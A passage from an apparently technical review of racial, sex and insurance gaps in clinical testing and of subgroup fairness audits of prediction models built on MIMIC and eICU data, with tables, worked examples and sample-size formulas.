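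The paper states that race in MIMIC-IV generally comes from the patient or a relative, and that staff record it themselves when neither can answer. It gives no source for this, though several of its authors work at the MIT laboratory that maintains MIMIC and may know it first-hand.

### Results for other tests

The direction of the gap depends on the test. *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex* (Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues, 2025) covers 184,178 ICU admissions at 161 US hospitals, including Beth Israel. After adjustment for SOFA score, hospital, age and other factors, Black patients had 14% lower odds of a blood gas test than white patients, Asian patients had 19% lower odds, and women had 7% lower odds than men. Pradhan and colleagues cite this study as similar to theirs, but the two studies found gaps in opposite directions for Black patients. This is surprising because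 laboratories often measure lactate and blood gases together. The difference may arise because Matos and colleagues included patients without sepsis and patients from many other hospitals.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues found that most of the raw gap in emergency department testing between white and Black patients disappeared after matching. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points that fell to 1.7 points after matching. The table gives the matched gaps in Boston and at a Michigan hospital. Positive numbers mean that white patients got more tests.

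| Test | Boston, percentage points | Michigan, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

Black patients got more troponin tests, which doctors use to check for heart damage. A general reluctance to test Black patients would not explain this. The results from the two hospitals agree closely, so chance or a quirk of Boston's records is an unlikely explanation, but the agreement doesn't show which group got the right number of tests.

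### How a missing test affects a model

When nobody orders a test, the record has no result for it. Researchers often fill in a normal value, assuming that doctors would have tested anyone who seemed unwell. A model trained on these records then learns partly from patients' illnesses and partly from the staff's decisions about whom to test.

A doctor's decision to order a test can be very informative about the patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two other Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having an order on file, regardless of the result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Doctors rarely order a white blood cell count at 4 am unless they are already worried. Patients with a normal count at that hour had a survival rate of 85%, compared with 91% for patients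 with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, looked for similar patterns in MIMIC-III. They took 23,426 adults who had an arterial line (a tube in an artery for monitoring blood pressure) and counted their measurements and the hours without any. After adjusting for SOFA score and demographics, they estimated these averages for the first 24 hours:

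| Measurement | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Heart rate | 31.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Haematocrit (share of red cells in blood) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

The gaps in vital sign readings were only 3% to 5%, and the number of laboratory tests did not vary consistently by race. Age made a larger difference. Patients over 65 had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30, but older patients had fewer laboratory tests. Shi and colleagues found no clear pattern by insurance or language.

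They also trained models to predict death in the ICU within the next 12 hours. A model that used only the numbers of measurements and gaps reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the actual values. This shows how much a model can learn from staff behaviour alone. It doesn't mean that the first model was relying on race or age, because staff monitor sicker patients more closely.

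Missing test results do more harm when the test defines the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 90 of the infected patients in group A but only 60 in group B. If researchers count untested patients as uninfected, the infection rate appears to be 9% in group A and 6% in group B. A model may then underestimate the risk in group B, which could lead doctors to test that group even less. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call different testing rates between groups *disparate censorship* and lower testing rates among patients at the same risk *undertesting*.

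Mathematical analysis and simulations show that undertesting doesn't always make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. If the groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk for given symptoms, the model ranks both equally well. If one group is sicker overall, undertesting that group can create a large gap in accuracy, but undertesting the healthier group does little harm to the ranking. A gap can also arise when a disease has different symptoms in each group but doctors choose whom to test by the symptoms typical of one. These results don't cover calibration, and the predicted risks can still be too low because the training data omit real cases.

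### When a gap in care is evidence of bias

For a gap to count as unequal treatment, the same clinician would have to have decided differently about the same patient if the patient had appeared to belong to another group. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(b) - Y(w) \mid M = 1]$$

Here $Y(b)$ is the decision if the clinician perceives the patient as Black, $Y(w)$ is the decision if the clinician perceives the patient as white, and $M = 1$ limits the average to patients who reached the point where that decision is made. Only one of the two decisions happens for each patient, so researchers must compare different patients. This works if the groups overlap enough to compare and if, among patients with the same recorded facts, perceived race is unrelated to anything else that would affect the decision.

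In Gaebler and colleagues' main example, a prosecutor reads a police report and decides whether to charge someone, so a researcher with the same report knows everything the prosecutor knew. A doctor also sees and talks to the patient, and MIMIC-IV preserves little of that beyond vital signs, diagnoses, complaints and test results. Coggan and colleagues say they could not measure income, medical history or whether a relative was there to speak for the patient. The record also doesn't reliably show whether a patient refused admission or had someone at home to help. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* reports that the critical care datasets it used don't record the context in which staff ordered a test.

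The definition also depends on the race that staff perceived. A clerk's guess could match the doctor's perception more closely than self-report does, though self-report is the right standard for most purposes.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) warns that leaving out a relevant factor can create a false gap between groups, while adjusting for a factor that doesn't justify different treatment can hide a real gap. It cites a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job, so comparing only workers with the same education would have hidden its effect. Similarly, if doctors admitted well-insured patients more readily, adjusting for insurance could shrink the measured racial gap in admissions even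 though the decisions would still be unfair.

A clinician's severity score can hide bias in the same way. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients arrive, and 50 in each group urgently need care. The nurse scores all 50 of those white patients as urgent, but only 30 of those Black patients. If the doctor admits exactly the patients with urgent scores, 50% of white patients and 30% of Black patients are admitted, yet admission rates are equal among patients with the same score. Adjusting for the score tests only whether the doctor treated patients differently after triage, and it can miss bias even there. The Black patients with non-urgent scores are sicker on average than the white patients with those scores, so equal admission rates between them could mean that the doctor also overlooked the Black patients' needs.

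This is why Coggan and colleagues' separate analysis of triage is useful. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues also repeated their matching without the triage score and got similar results, so biased triage scores probably didn't hide a much larger gap in laboratory testing. The SOFA score is less subjective because it comes from measurements, but it can also be biased if researchers fill in missing results as normal, because patients who get fewer tests will then look healthier than they are.

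Researchers can also compare test results. If doctors test Black patients only when they are very ill, those patients' results should be worse on average. In the lactate study, non-white patients had a higher median on the first day, 2.5 mmol/L against 2.2 for white patients. But Jung and colleagues explain that such averages can mislead, because doctors could use the same threshold for everyone and still get worse results in one group if more of its members are far above it. The lactate result is therefore weak evidence that doctors were slower to test non-white patients, especially as Black patients had higher adjusted odds of a test.

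### Why the cause still matters for training models

Researchers who build models can reply, as Pradhan and colleagues do for lactate, that a gap in testing matters whatever its cause because a model will learn from it. *BOLD*, a dataset that pairs blood gas tests with oxygen readings, illustrates how too few tests in some groups make it hard to measure how well a device or model works for them.

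The reply is a good reason to check testing rates before training any model, but the harm and the remedy depend on the cause. If the 1.7-point gap in blood counts arose because white patients got unnecessary tests, treating untested Black patients as healthy might introduce few errors. If Black patients missed tests they needed, the same assumption would turn real illnesses into normal results. Shi and colleagues recommend including testing patterns in models, but this could also teach a model to reproduce the staff's habits. A hospital could find out which group doctors were testing wrongly by testing a random sample of untested patients and comparing how often the results were abnormal in each group.

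## Audits of prediction models by race, sex and insurance

In a subgroup audit on MIMIC, the analyst chooses the patients and an outcome, gives each patient one value for race, sex or insurance, trains a model, sets a threshold, and compares the model's errors between groups. Choices at each step can change the result. A readmission model from April 2026 is a useful worked example because its developer reports that all 16 demographic groups passed its audit.

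### The steps, in a model that passed

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) used MIMIC-IV to predict whether a patient would have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of going home. The cohort has 415,231 adult admissions that lasted at least a day and didn't end in death. A readmission followed 18% of them. MIMIC-IV covers one hospital, so a patient readmitted elsewhere counts as not readmitted. If Medicaid patients were readmitted elsewhere more often than others, the recorded outcome would be less accurate for them, and the audit could not detect that difference in accuracy.

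The analyst also has to decide how to classify patients whose recorded race or insurance changes between admissions. People do change insurance, so the best value is usually the one on file at the admission where the model makes its prediction. Using the latest value would mix in later events, so that someone who lost a job through illness and then enrolled in Medicaid would count as a Medicaid patient before the illness. A changed race entry is more likely to be a mistake or a correction, so the most frequent entry is a reasonable choice. But patients who return often have more chances to get an informative entry than patients who die during their first stay. A careful analyst would run the audit under two rules and report whether the result changed. Adisa does not say which rule the study used.

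The analyst then trains the model on some admissions and tests it on others. Adisa trained on the earliest 70% of admissions and tested on the latest 15%, or 62,285 admissions. MIMIC-IV's shifted dates allow only a rough ordering of different patients' admissions, and Adisa doesn't explain the method used to order them. The audited model uses 26 features, including race and insurance. Leaving those two out would not guarantee equal errors across groups, because other features, such as earlier admissions, carry some of the same information.

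Adisa set the threshold at a predicted risk of 22.85%, the point that maximises sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A hospital that could offer follow-up visits to only a few patients would need a higher threshold, and the gaps between groups might differ at that threshold.

The last step is to compare the groups. Adisa's criteria for passing were that the best and worst groups for each attribute differ by at most 0.05 in AUROC and at most 10 percentage points in the false negative rate.

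| Group | Test admissions | AUROC | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.689 | 38.6% |
| Black | 11,299 | 0.694 | 38.7% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.684 | 39.5% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.683 | 37.2% |
| Other or unknown race | 4,119 | 0.690 | 40.5% |
| Men | 28,592 | 0.690 | 39.1% |
| Women | 33,693 | 0.689 | 38.5% |
| Medicare | 31,738 | 0.695 | 38.3% |
| Medicaid | 11,213 | 0.678 | 40.5% |
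| Private insurance | 17,552 | 0.685 | 38.7% |
| Other insurance | 1,737 | 0.708 | 37.3% |

The largest AUROC gap was 0.011 for race and 0.030 for insurance. AUROC for the five age groups, not shown in the table, ranged from 0.685 to 0.697.

The insurance rows include a "private" category, but version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, which Adisa names as the source, has no such category. Adisa may have used a later version or built the category some other way. Without knowing which, it's hard to tell who the "private" and "other" patients are.

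### Earlier audits

*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) is the best-known audit with a bad result. Röösli and colleagues examined a standard MIMIC-III model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Several dozen research teams had already built on this model without reporting a fairness check. Röösli and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-III, then on 6,066 intensive care patients at Stanford, and then retrained it on Stanford's data.

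| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Sensitivity at a 50% threshold | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| Medicaid compared with private | Worse | Little difference | Worse |
| Black compared with white | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The Medicaid gap disappeared when the model was tested at Stanford and returned after retraining, so it isn't a fixed property of the model or of Medicaid patients. The racial gap was more consistent, but the racial comparison for the retrained model is weak because the whole Stanford cohort includes only about 33 deaths among Black patients, and the test set had only some of them.

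Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable verdict in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They trained five deep learning models to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, using 43,005 ICU stays. They kept only each patient's first ICU stay, which avoided the problem of changing entries. The largest AUROC gap for any attribute was 0.08, and they judged the models "in general fair".

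Two of their grouping choices could have hidden gaps. They dropped patients with unknown attributes, a group that had very high mortality in MIMIC-III. They also merged Medicaid and Medicare patients into one group and compared it with privately insured patients. In Röösli and colleagues' Boston cohort, Medicare patients outnumbered Medicaid patients seven to one, so results for a merged group like this mostly reflect how well a model works for older people. The "private" group is doubtful for the same reason as in Adisa's audit.

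Kakadiaris (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm*, predicted whether an ICU stay would last at least four days. The model did not use race, sex or insurance. Kakadiaris trained it three times, with different ways of handling missing test results, and got these sensitivities for long stays:

| Missing results | White | Black | Medicare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
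| Left blank | 57% | 57% | 55% | 69% |
| Filled with the mean | 55% | 48% | 54% | 69% |
| Filled with the median | 53% | 58% | 50% | 66% |

Depending on that choice, the model works equally well for Black and white patients, worse for Black patients, or better for them. The figures for Black patients cover only 60 long stays, so the drop from 57% to 48% is about five stays. The two sensitivities in the top row are equal, but Kakadiaris describes the difference between them as substantial. The group results cover only 1,832 of the 9,156 test stays, which Kakadiaris does not explain, and the same patient can appear in both the training and test data.

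### Why the verdicts differ

The four audits disagree most clearly about insurance:

| Audit | Outcome | Insurance groups | Result for Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | Death in hospital | Medicare, Medicaid, private, other | Worse than private in Boston |
| Meng and colleagues | Death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid together, private | Not measured separately |
| Kakadiaris | ICU stay of four days or more | Medicare, Medicaid, other | Better than Medicare |
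| Adisa | Readmission within 30 days | Medicare, Medicaid, private, other | Lowest AUROC, but passed |

Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the outcomes have little in common. Kakadiaris included patients who died, so a death on the second day counts as a short stay, just as a quick recovery does. A model could predict deaths badly and lengths of stay well for the same group.

The choice of measure alone can reverse an audit's result. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to make a MIMIC-IV mortality model fairer, including reweighting, which gives some patients more influence during training. Reweighting cut the false positive rate to nearly zero in every racial and insurance group, mainly because the reweighted model flagged few patients at all. That model would have easily passed an audit of false positives, but its typical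 sensitivity for the racial groups was between 15% and 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods.

Thresholds are also hard to compare between models. Al Noman and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care using the same 50% threshold as Röösli and colleagues, yet most of their models detected far more than 26% of deaths. A predicted "50%" evidently did not mean the same thing in the two studies. Among patients who survived, Al Noman and colleagues' original model wrongly flagged about 31% of those on Medicare at that threshold, compared with 23% of those on Medicaid and 23% of the rest. An audit that used only AUROC would not show this gap.

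Analysts set their own limits on how large a gap between groups counts as fair. Meng and colleagues considered a gap of 0.08 fair, but it would have exceeded Adisa's limit of 0.05. Adisa gives no medical reason for that limit, which is generous for such a weak model. The audited model's AUROC is 0.689, so a gap of 0.05 is about a quarter of its advantage over random guessing.

### Whether illness explains an insurance gap

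Adisa attributes the insurance gap to "payer-complexity confounding rather than algorithmic bias", presumably meaning that the complexity of patients' illnesses varies with their insurance. The study didn't test this explanation.

The explanation is plausible in principle. Medicare eligibility depends mainly on age and disability, and Medicaid eligibility mainly on low income, so the groups differ in health before any model is used. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups with different mixes of patients.

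Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk of death exactly right. Of 1,000 privately insured patients, 800 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 50% risk. Of 1,000 Medicare patients, 500 have a 20% risk and 500 have a 50% risk. The AUROC is 0.80 for the privately insured patients and 0.66 for the Medicare patients, because no Medicare patients have a very low risk. Meng and colleagues found a pattern like this in MIMIC-IV, where groups with higher death rates had lower AUROCs (a correlation of −0.92).

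Adisa's figures don't fit this explanation well. AUROC was higher for Medicare patients, who are older and presumably sicker, than for privately insured patients. The 0.030 gap is between Medicaid and "other" insurance, which has only 1,737 admissions. If 18% of those led to a readmission, the margin of error for that group's AUROC is roughly ±0.03, so chance could account for the whole gap. Without that group, the largest insurance gap is 0.017, between Medicare and Medicaid.

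Differences in how ill the patients were also don't easily explain Röösli and colleagues' result. In their Boston test data, 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients died, yet the model ranked Medicaid patients less accurately. The two groups could have had different mixes of high-risk and low-risk patients despite their similar death rates.

One way to test the explanation is to check calibration within each insurance group. A good model with all the relevant information, including insurance, should predict risks that match the actual rates in every group, however ill the patients are. Röösli and colleagues' model failed this check in Boston, where it significantly underestimated the risk for Medicare patients and slightly overestimated it for Medicaid patients. At Stanford, Medicare patients also had more chronic illness than other patients with the same predicted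 risk. A different mix of patients would not by itself make the predictions wrong, so these results suggest a fault in the model.

The other test is to compare similar patients. An analyst could weight the Medicaid patients so that their mix of ages, diagnoses and earlier admissions matched that of privately insured patients, then recalculate the AUROC. If the gap disappeared, the mix of patients would explain it. If it remained, either the model works less well for comparable Medicaid patients or the records leave out something important. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted comparisons like this, but warn that they can be invalid if the data misrepresent the patients. For instance, if doctors recorded fewer of Medicaid patients' illnesses, the weighting would match them with healthier privately insured patients.

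Even if illness explained the gap, a discharge planner who relied on Adisa's model would still miss a larger share of readmissions among Medicaid patients (40.5%) than among privately insured patients (38.7%). The remedy, such as collecting better data on complex illnesses, depends on the cause. Improving the remedy also requires knowing what insurance stands for, and Al Noman and colleagues caution against treating insurance as a direct measure of social and economic status.

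### What a pass establishes

Adisa's pass is reasonable evidence that one model missed similar shares of readmissions across broad groups at one hospital and one threshold. It doesn't mean that the model works well for any of these groups, since the model misses nearly four in ten readmissions and 71% of its alarms are false. The audit tested only one of the study's three models, and not the one with the best AUROC.

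False positive rates could still differ widely between groups. Adisa reported neither these rates nor readmission rates by group. The model's PPV, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, was about 29% in every group. If one group had a readmission rate of 25% and another had 15%, with the same PPV and false negative rate, then by Chouldechova's equation the model would wrongly flag 51% of the patients in the first group who were not readmitted, and 27% of those in the second.

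Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that the right measure depends on how staff use the prediction. For readmission, they prioritize the false negative rate, because a missed patient goes home without extra support. For death in hospital, they prioritize calibration, because doctors may use the predicted risk itself when discussing treatment with families. By that standard, Adisa compared the right error rate, but Meng and colleagues compared AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

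KAISEN is an audit tool that its makers tested in July 2026 on simulated patients. They built known gaps into the data to check whether the tool found them, so the results don't show how large gaps are in real hospitals. They point out that when an audit finds no gap, it can mean that there is none, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that there were too few patients. The part of the tool that tries to identify a gap's cause was right in all 144 cases when given the correct features. When given unrelated ones, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases and reported no material gap in 36 of them, without any warning.

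To find out whether an audit has enough patients, Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap that it would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and $p$ is a typical sensitivity, which they set at 30%. The formula treats both groups as equally small, so it is somewhat pessimistic when the other group is large. Applying it to the real audits gives these estimates for gaps in sensitivity, assuming that 18% of each of Adisa's groups were readmitted:

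| Audit and group | Patients or stays with the outcome | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kakadiaris, Medicaid | 35 | 31 points |
| Al Noman and colleagues, Black | 41 | 28 points |
| Kakadiaris, Black | 60 | 23 points |
| Adisa, Asian | About 355 | 10 points |
| Adisa, Medicaid | About 2,025 | 4 points |

Adisa's audit was therefore large enough to detect a gap at its own limit of 10 points, even for Asian patients. If either of the other two audits found no gap, that would be much weaker evidence that none exists. Audits that combine race with sex or insurance divide the same patients into even smaller groups.

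### Adding data from other sources

A common response to a failed audit is to train the model on more data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested whether this helps. They divided MIMIC-IV admissions into elective, emergency and urgent ones, trained a model to predict deaths in one type, and then added training data from the same type or another. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

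| Model for | Added data | Black | Hispanic | White | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Emergency | −4.2 | −1.8 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Elective | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Emergency | Urgent | −2.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Emergency | More emergency | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The largest drop is the least reliable because the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so one patient changes the accuracy by about six percentage points. The urgent group has 746 admissions in total, fewer than the 1,400 the study's standard design requires. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since a model that predicts everyone will survive can be highly accurate when deaths are rare.

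Tan and colleagues have better evidence from 12 hospitals in eICU, a public database of intensive care at 208 US hospitals. At one of the 12, adding data from any other hospital made the model more accurate for Black and white patients but nearly always less accurate for patients of other races. On average, the best choice of extra data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

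Adding data that included more members of a group, or that more closely resembled the hospital's own patients, did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Accuracy improved when the new data brought the share of the group the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. If a model flags 20% of a group but only 10% of the group dies, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Data from a hospital with a different death rate can widen this gap for one group while narrowing it for another. A hospital that adds data therefore has to repeat the audit, and needs enough patients from each group to do so.

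## Detailed and combined patient groups

Researchers split broad groups into detailed ones because an audit of five broad racial groups can miss a problem that affects only Korean patients. They also combine attributes into intersectional groups, such as Black women on Medicare, because checking race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only Black women. MIMIC-IV has enough demographic codes and patients for some of this work, but many of the resulting groups include only a few deaths.

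### How researchers merge the race codes

Researchers usually merge MIMIC-IV's 33 race codes into four to six groups, but they disagree about where some codes belong. The table compares Brown University's summary with the scheme used for emergency patients in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023).

| Code | Inpatients | Brown University | Movva and colleagues |
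|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 738 | Hispanic, Latino and Portuguese | White |
| South American | 369 | Not stated | Hispanic or Latino |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 257 | Asian American and Pacific Islander | Left out |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 481 | Not stated | Left out |
| Unknown | 9,552 | Unknown or other | Left out |

Brown's six groups together include all 223,452 inpatients, so the American Indian patients must be in one of them, but none of the group names includes them. Movva and colleagues followed Census guidelines in counting Portuguese and Brazilian patients as white, and acknowledge that some researchers dispute this.

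Classifying Portuguese patients as white or Hispanic affects the Hispanic group much more, because they would make up about 6% of that group but only about 0.5% of white inpatients. In the emergency data, liver disease was 2.5 times as common among Portuguese patients as among other white patients. If Hispanic patients otherwise had the same rate as those other white patients, including the Portuguese patients would raise the Hispanic rate by about 9%.

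Many researchers also put patients of unknown race into "other", which can make a model look better for minority patients than it is. Al Noman and colleagues' study of deaths in intensive care used the categories Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and "other". "Other" presumably includes patients of unknown race, who had by far the highest death rate in MIMIC-III. In the test data, 17% of "other" patients died, compared with 10% of white and 9% of Black patients. The model detected 75% of deaths among white patients, and 109 of 112 (97%) in the five "other" subgroups with at least five deaths. Many of these patients may have been too ill to state their race, so the result doesn't show that the model favours small racial minorities.

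### Twenty-six detailed groups in the emergency department

Movva and colleagues tested whether broad racial groups hide differences in how well risk scores work. They used 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients from MIMIC's emergency department data. In about 390,000 of those visits, the patient's code fit one of four broad groups, which the researchers divided into 26 detailed groups: 11 Hispanic, six white, five Asian and four Black.

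They tested five risk scores. Two of these, NEWS and CART, are existing scores based on vital signs and, for CART, age. The other three are models that they trained on 64 features, not including race, to predict one outcome each:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of going home (3%)

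For each group they calculated the AUROC, the false positive and false negative rates, and the AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits of the data and adjusted their significance tests for 312 comparisons.

Across the three trained models, at least one detailed group differed significantly from its broad group as a whole in 34 of the 48 combinations of broad group, outcome and measure. For example, on all three outcomes, AUPRC was lower for Brazilian patients than for white patients overall. Staff admitted Brazilian patients less often than other white patients, and the model missed more of their admissions and raised fewer false alarms.

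The best-known result from Movva and colleagues compares variation within broad groups to variation between them. They calculated the standard deviation of each measure across the four broad groups, then the average standard deviation across the detailed groups within a broad group. Variation within broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large.

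Chance probably explains some of that, because results for small groups vary more even when a model works equally well for everyone. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the broad groups until their average size matched that of the detailed groups, and the result held. However, that average is about 15,000 visits because one detailed group has 224,969, while half of the detailed groups have fewer than 2,000. The shrunken broad groups were therefore still much larger than a typical detailed group. The significance tests for individual groups are stronger evidence because they account for each group's size.

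Another limitation is that the records gave only a broad category for 92% of white patients' visits and 83% of Black patients' visits, compared with 39% for Asian patients and 9% for Hispanic patients. The paper calls these shares of patients, but they match its counts of visits. Four of the 26 groups that Movva and colleagues treated as detailed are made up of patients with only a broad category. The study can therefore show little about differences among most white or Black patients.

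Patients with a detailed code may also differ from others in the same broad group. Black patients recorded as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer other illnesses than those recorded only as Black, perhaps because more of them were immigrants. MIMIC's makers told Movva and colleagues that staff collect race mainly at registration. The makers said they knew of no changes to this process, but that doesn't establish whether staff asked every patient for a detailed group.

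Several things probably cause the differences in performance. Outcome rates explain part of the variation in AUPRC and the error rates. Illness rates also differ between the groups. For example, an underactive thyroid was about three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Group size isn't the main cause, since it had no significant correlation with the models' performance on admissions and critical outcomes.

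Within three of the four broad groups, the link between the nurse's triage score and a critical outcome also varied by detailed group, so the same score can imply different risks. Adding a fixed adjustment for each detailed group would not fully solve these problems, because it would leave each group's AUROC unchanged.

These results come from one emergency department, and Movva and colleagues warn against applying the findings about specific groups to other regions. *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (2023) reports a similar problem in chest X-ray models.

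### Thirty combinations of race, sex and insurance

Al Noman and colleagues combined five racial categories, two sexes and three insurance types into 30 intersectional groups. Their test data had 4,400 ICU stays and 494 deaths. Each group had between 9 and 817 stays and between 1 and 101 deaths, with medians of about 46 stays and five deaths.

They did this analysis on a model they had adjusted to give each intersectional group equal weight. They first trained it on 17,883 stays, then retrained its final layers on a sample with the same number of stays from each group, so the size of the smallest group limited the size of the sample. Retraining lowered the false positive rate for Medicare patients from about 31% to 23%, while sensitivity stayed at around 80% or more in each insurance group.

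Reweighting missed most of the deaths in a typical racial group, but it had good accuracy and AUROC and few false positives, so a hospital that didn't check sensitivity could easily have chosen it.

The table shows the adjusted model's sensitivity for some of the groups. The 95% intervals, calculated here from the published counts, give the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with each result.

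| Group | Stays | Deaths | Deaths detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 33 | 80% | 66–90% |
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 94% | 74–99% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Black men, Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 43–90% |
| Hispanic women, other insurance | 39 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 28 | 68% | 53–80% |
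| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 78% | 69–85% |

The most striking gap is between the two groups of Black women, 94% against 40%. If the model were equally good at detecting deaths in both, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the 17 intersectional groups with at least five deaths form 136 pairs, so chance alone would probably produce some gaps like this. The gap may also have more to do with age than insurance, since most Medicare patients are over 65.

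Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40% figure is imprecise, and argue that differences also appear in larger groups. The evidence for a difference in sensitivity is weak even in these groups, because the 10-point gap between white women with other insurance and white men on Medicare could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference in false positives is stronger, because each group has many more survivors than deaths. The model wrongly flagged 15% of the surviving white women with other insurance and 23% of the surviving white men on Medicare, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance.

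Dividing patients into intersectional groups can make a model look less fair even if it has no problem specific to those groups. Many audits report the gap between the best and worst groups. The rate for all Black patients is a weighted average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so one of those two rates must be at least as high as the average and the other no higher than it. Splitting groups can therefore only widen the reported gap or leave it unchanged.

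Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, tried to separate real gaps from those that arise by chance. They used All of Us, a US research programme that combines health records with surveys. For a model that predicts strokes, the gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points by race and 3.2 by sex, but 9.4 across the four combinations of race and sex. The observed gaps were no larger than those they estimated would arise if group membership were random. Results were less clear for models that predict bleeding in people taking antidepressants. One measure of unfairness exceeded their 10% limit, but the confidence intervals for the groups' error rates overlapped heavily.

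### Confidence intervals for small groups

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than the usual formula. Write $\hat p$ for the observed sensitivity, $n$ for the number of deaths and $p$ for the unknown true sensitivity. The method keeps every value of $p$ for which the observed result would not be surprising:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

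Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{1.96^2}{2n} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{1.96^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{1.96^2}{n}}$$

For two detected deaths out of five, $\hat p = 0.4$ and $n = 5$, so the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The model might therefore miss anywhere from 23% to 88% of deaths in this group.

The usual formula puts $\hat p$ instead of $p$ under the square root. It gives a range of −3% to 83% for this group, which includes impossible negative values. The model detected all five deaths among the Hispanic women, so the usual formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's method gives 57% to 100%.

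### How many deaths an audit needs

Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another. A version of Roy and colleagues' formula for the smallest detectable gap gives the number of deaths an audit needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this one at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = 7.85\cdot\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85\cdot\frac{0.16 + 0.21}{0.01} \approx 290$$

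The constant 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, values set by the significance level and the chance of detection. If the better-served group is so large that its sensitivity is known almost exactly, its term is negligible and the smaller group needs about 165 deaths. The table gives the same calculation for larger gaps and the number of the 30 intersectional groups with enough deaths. The formula is only approximate for the smallest numbers.

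| True sensitivities | Deaths needed in each group | Groups with enough | Deaths needed if the other group is very large | Groups with enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 2 | 47 | 3 |
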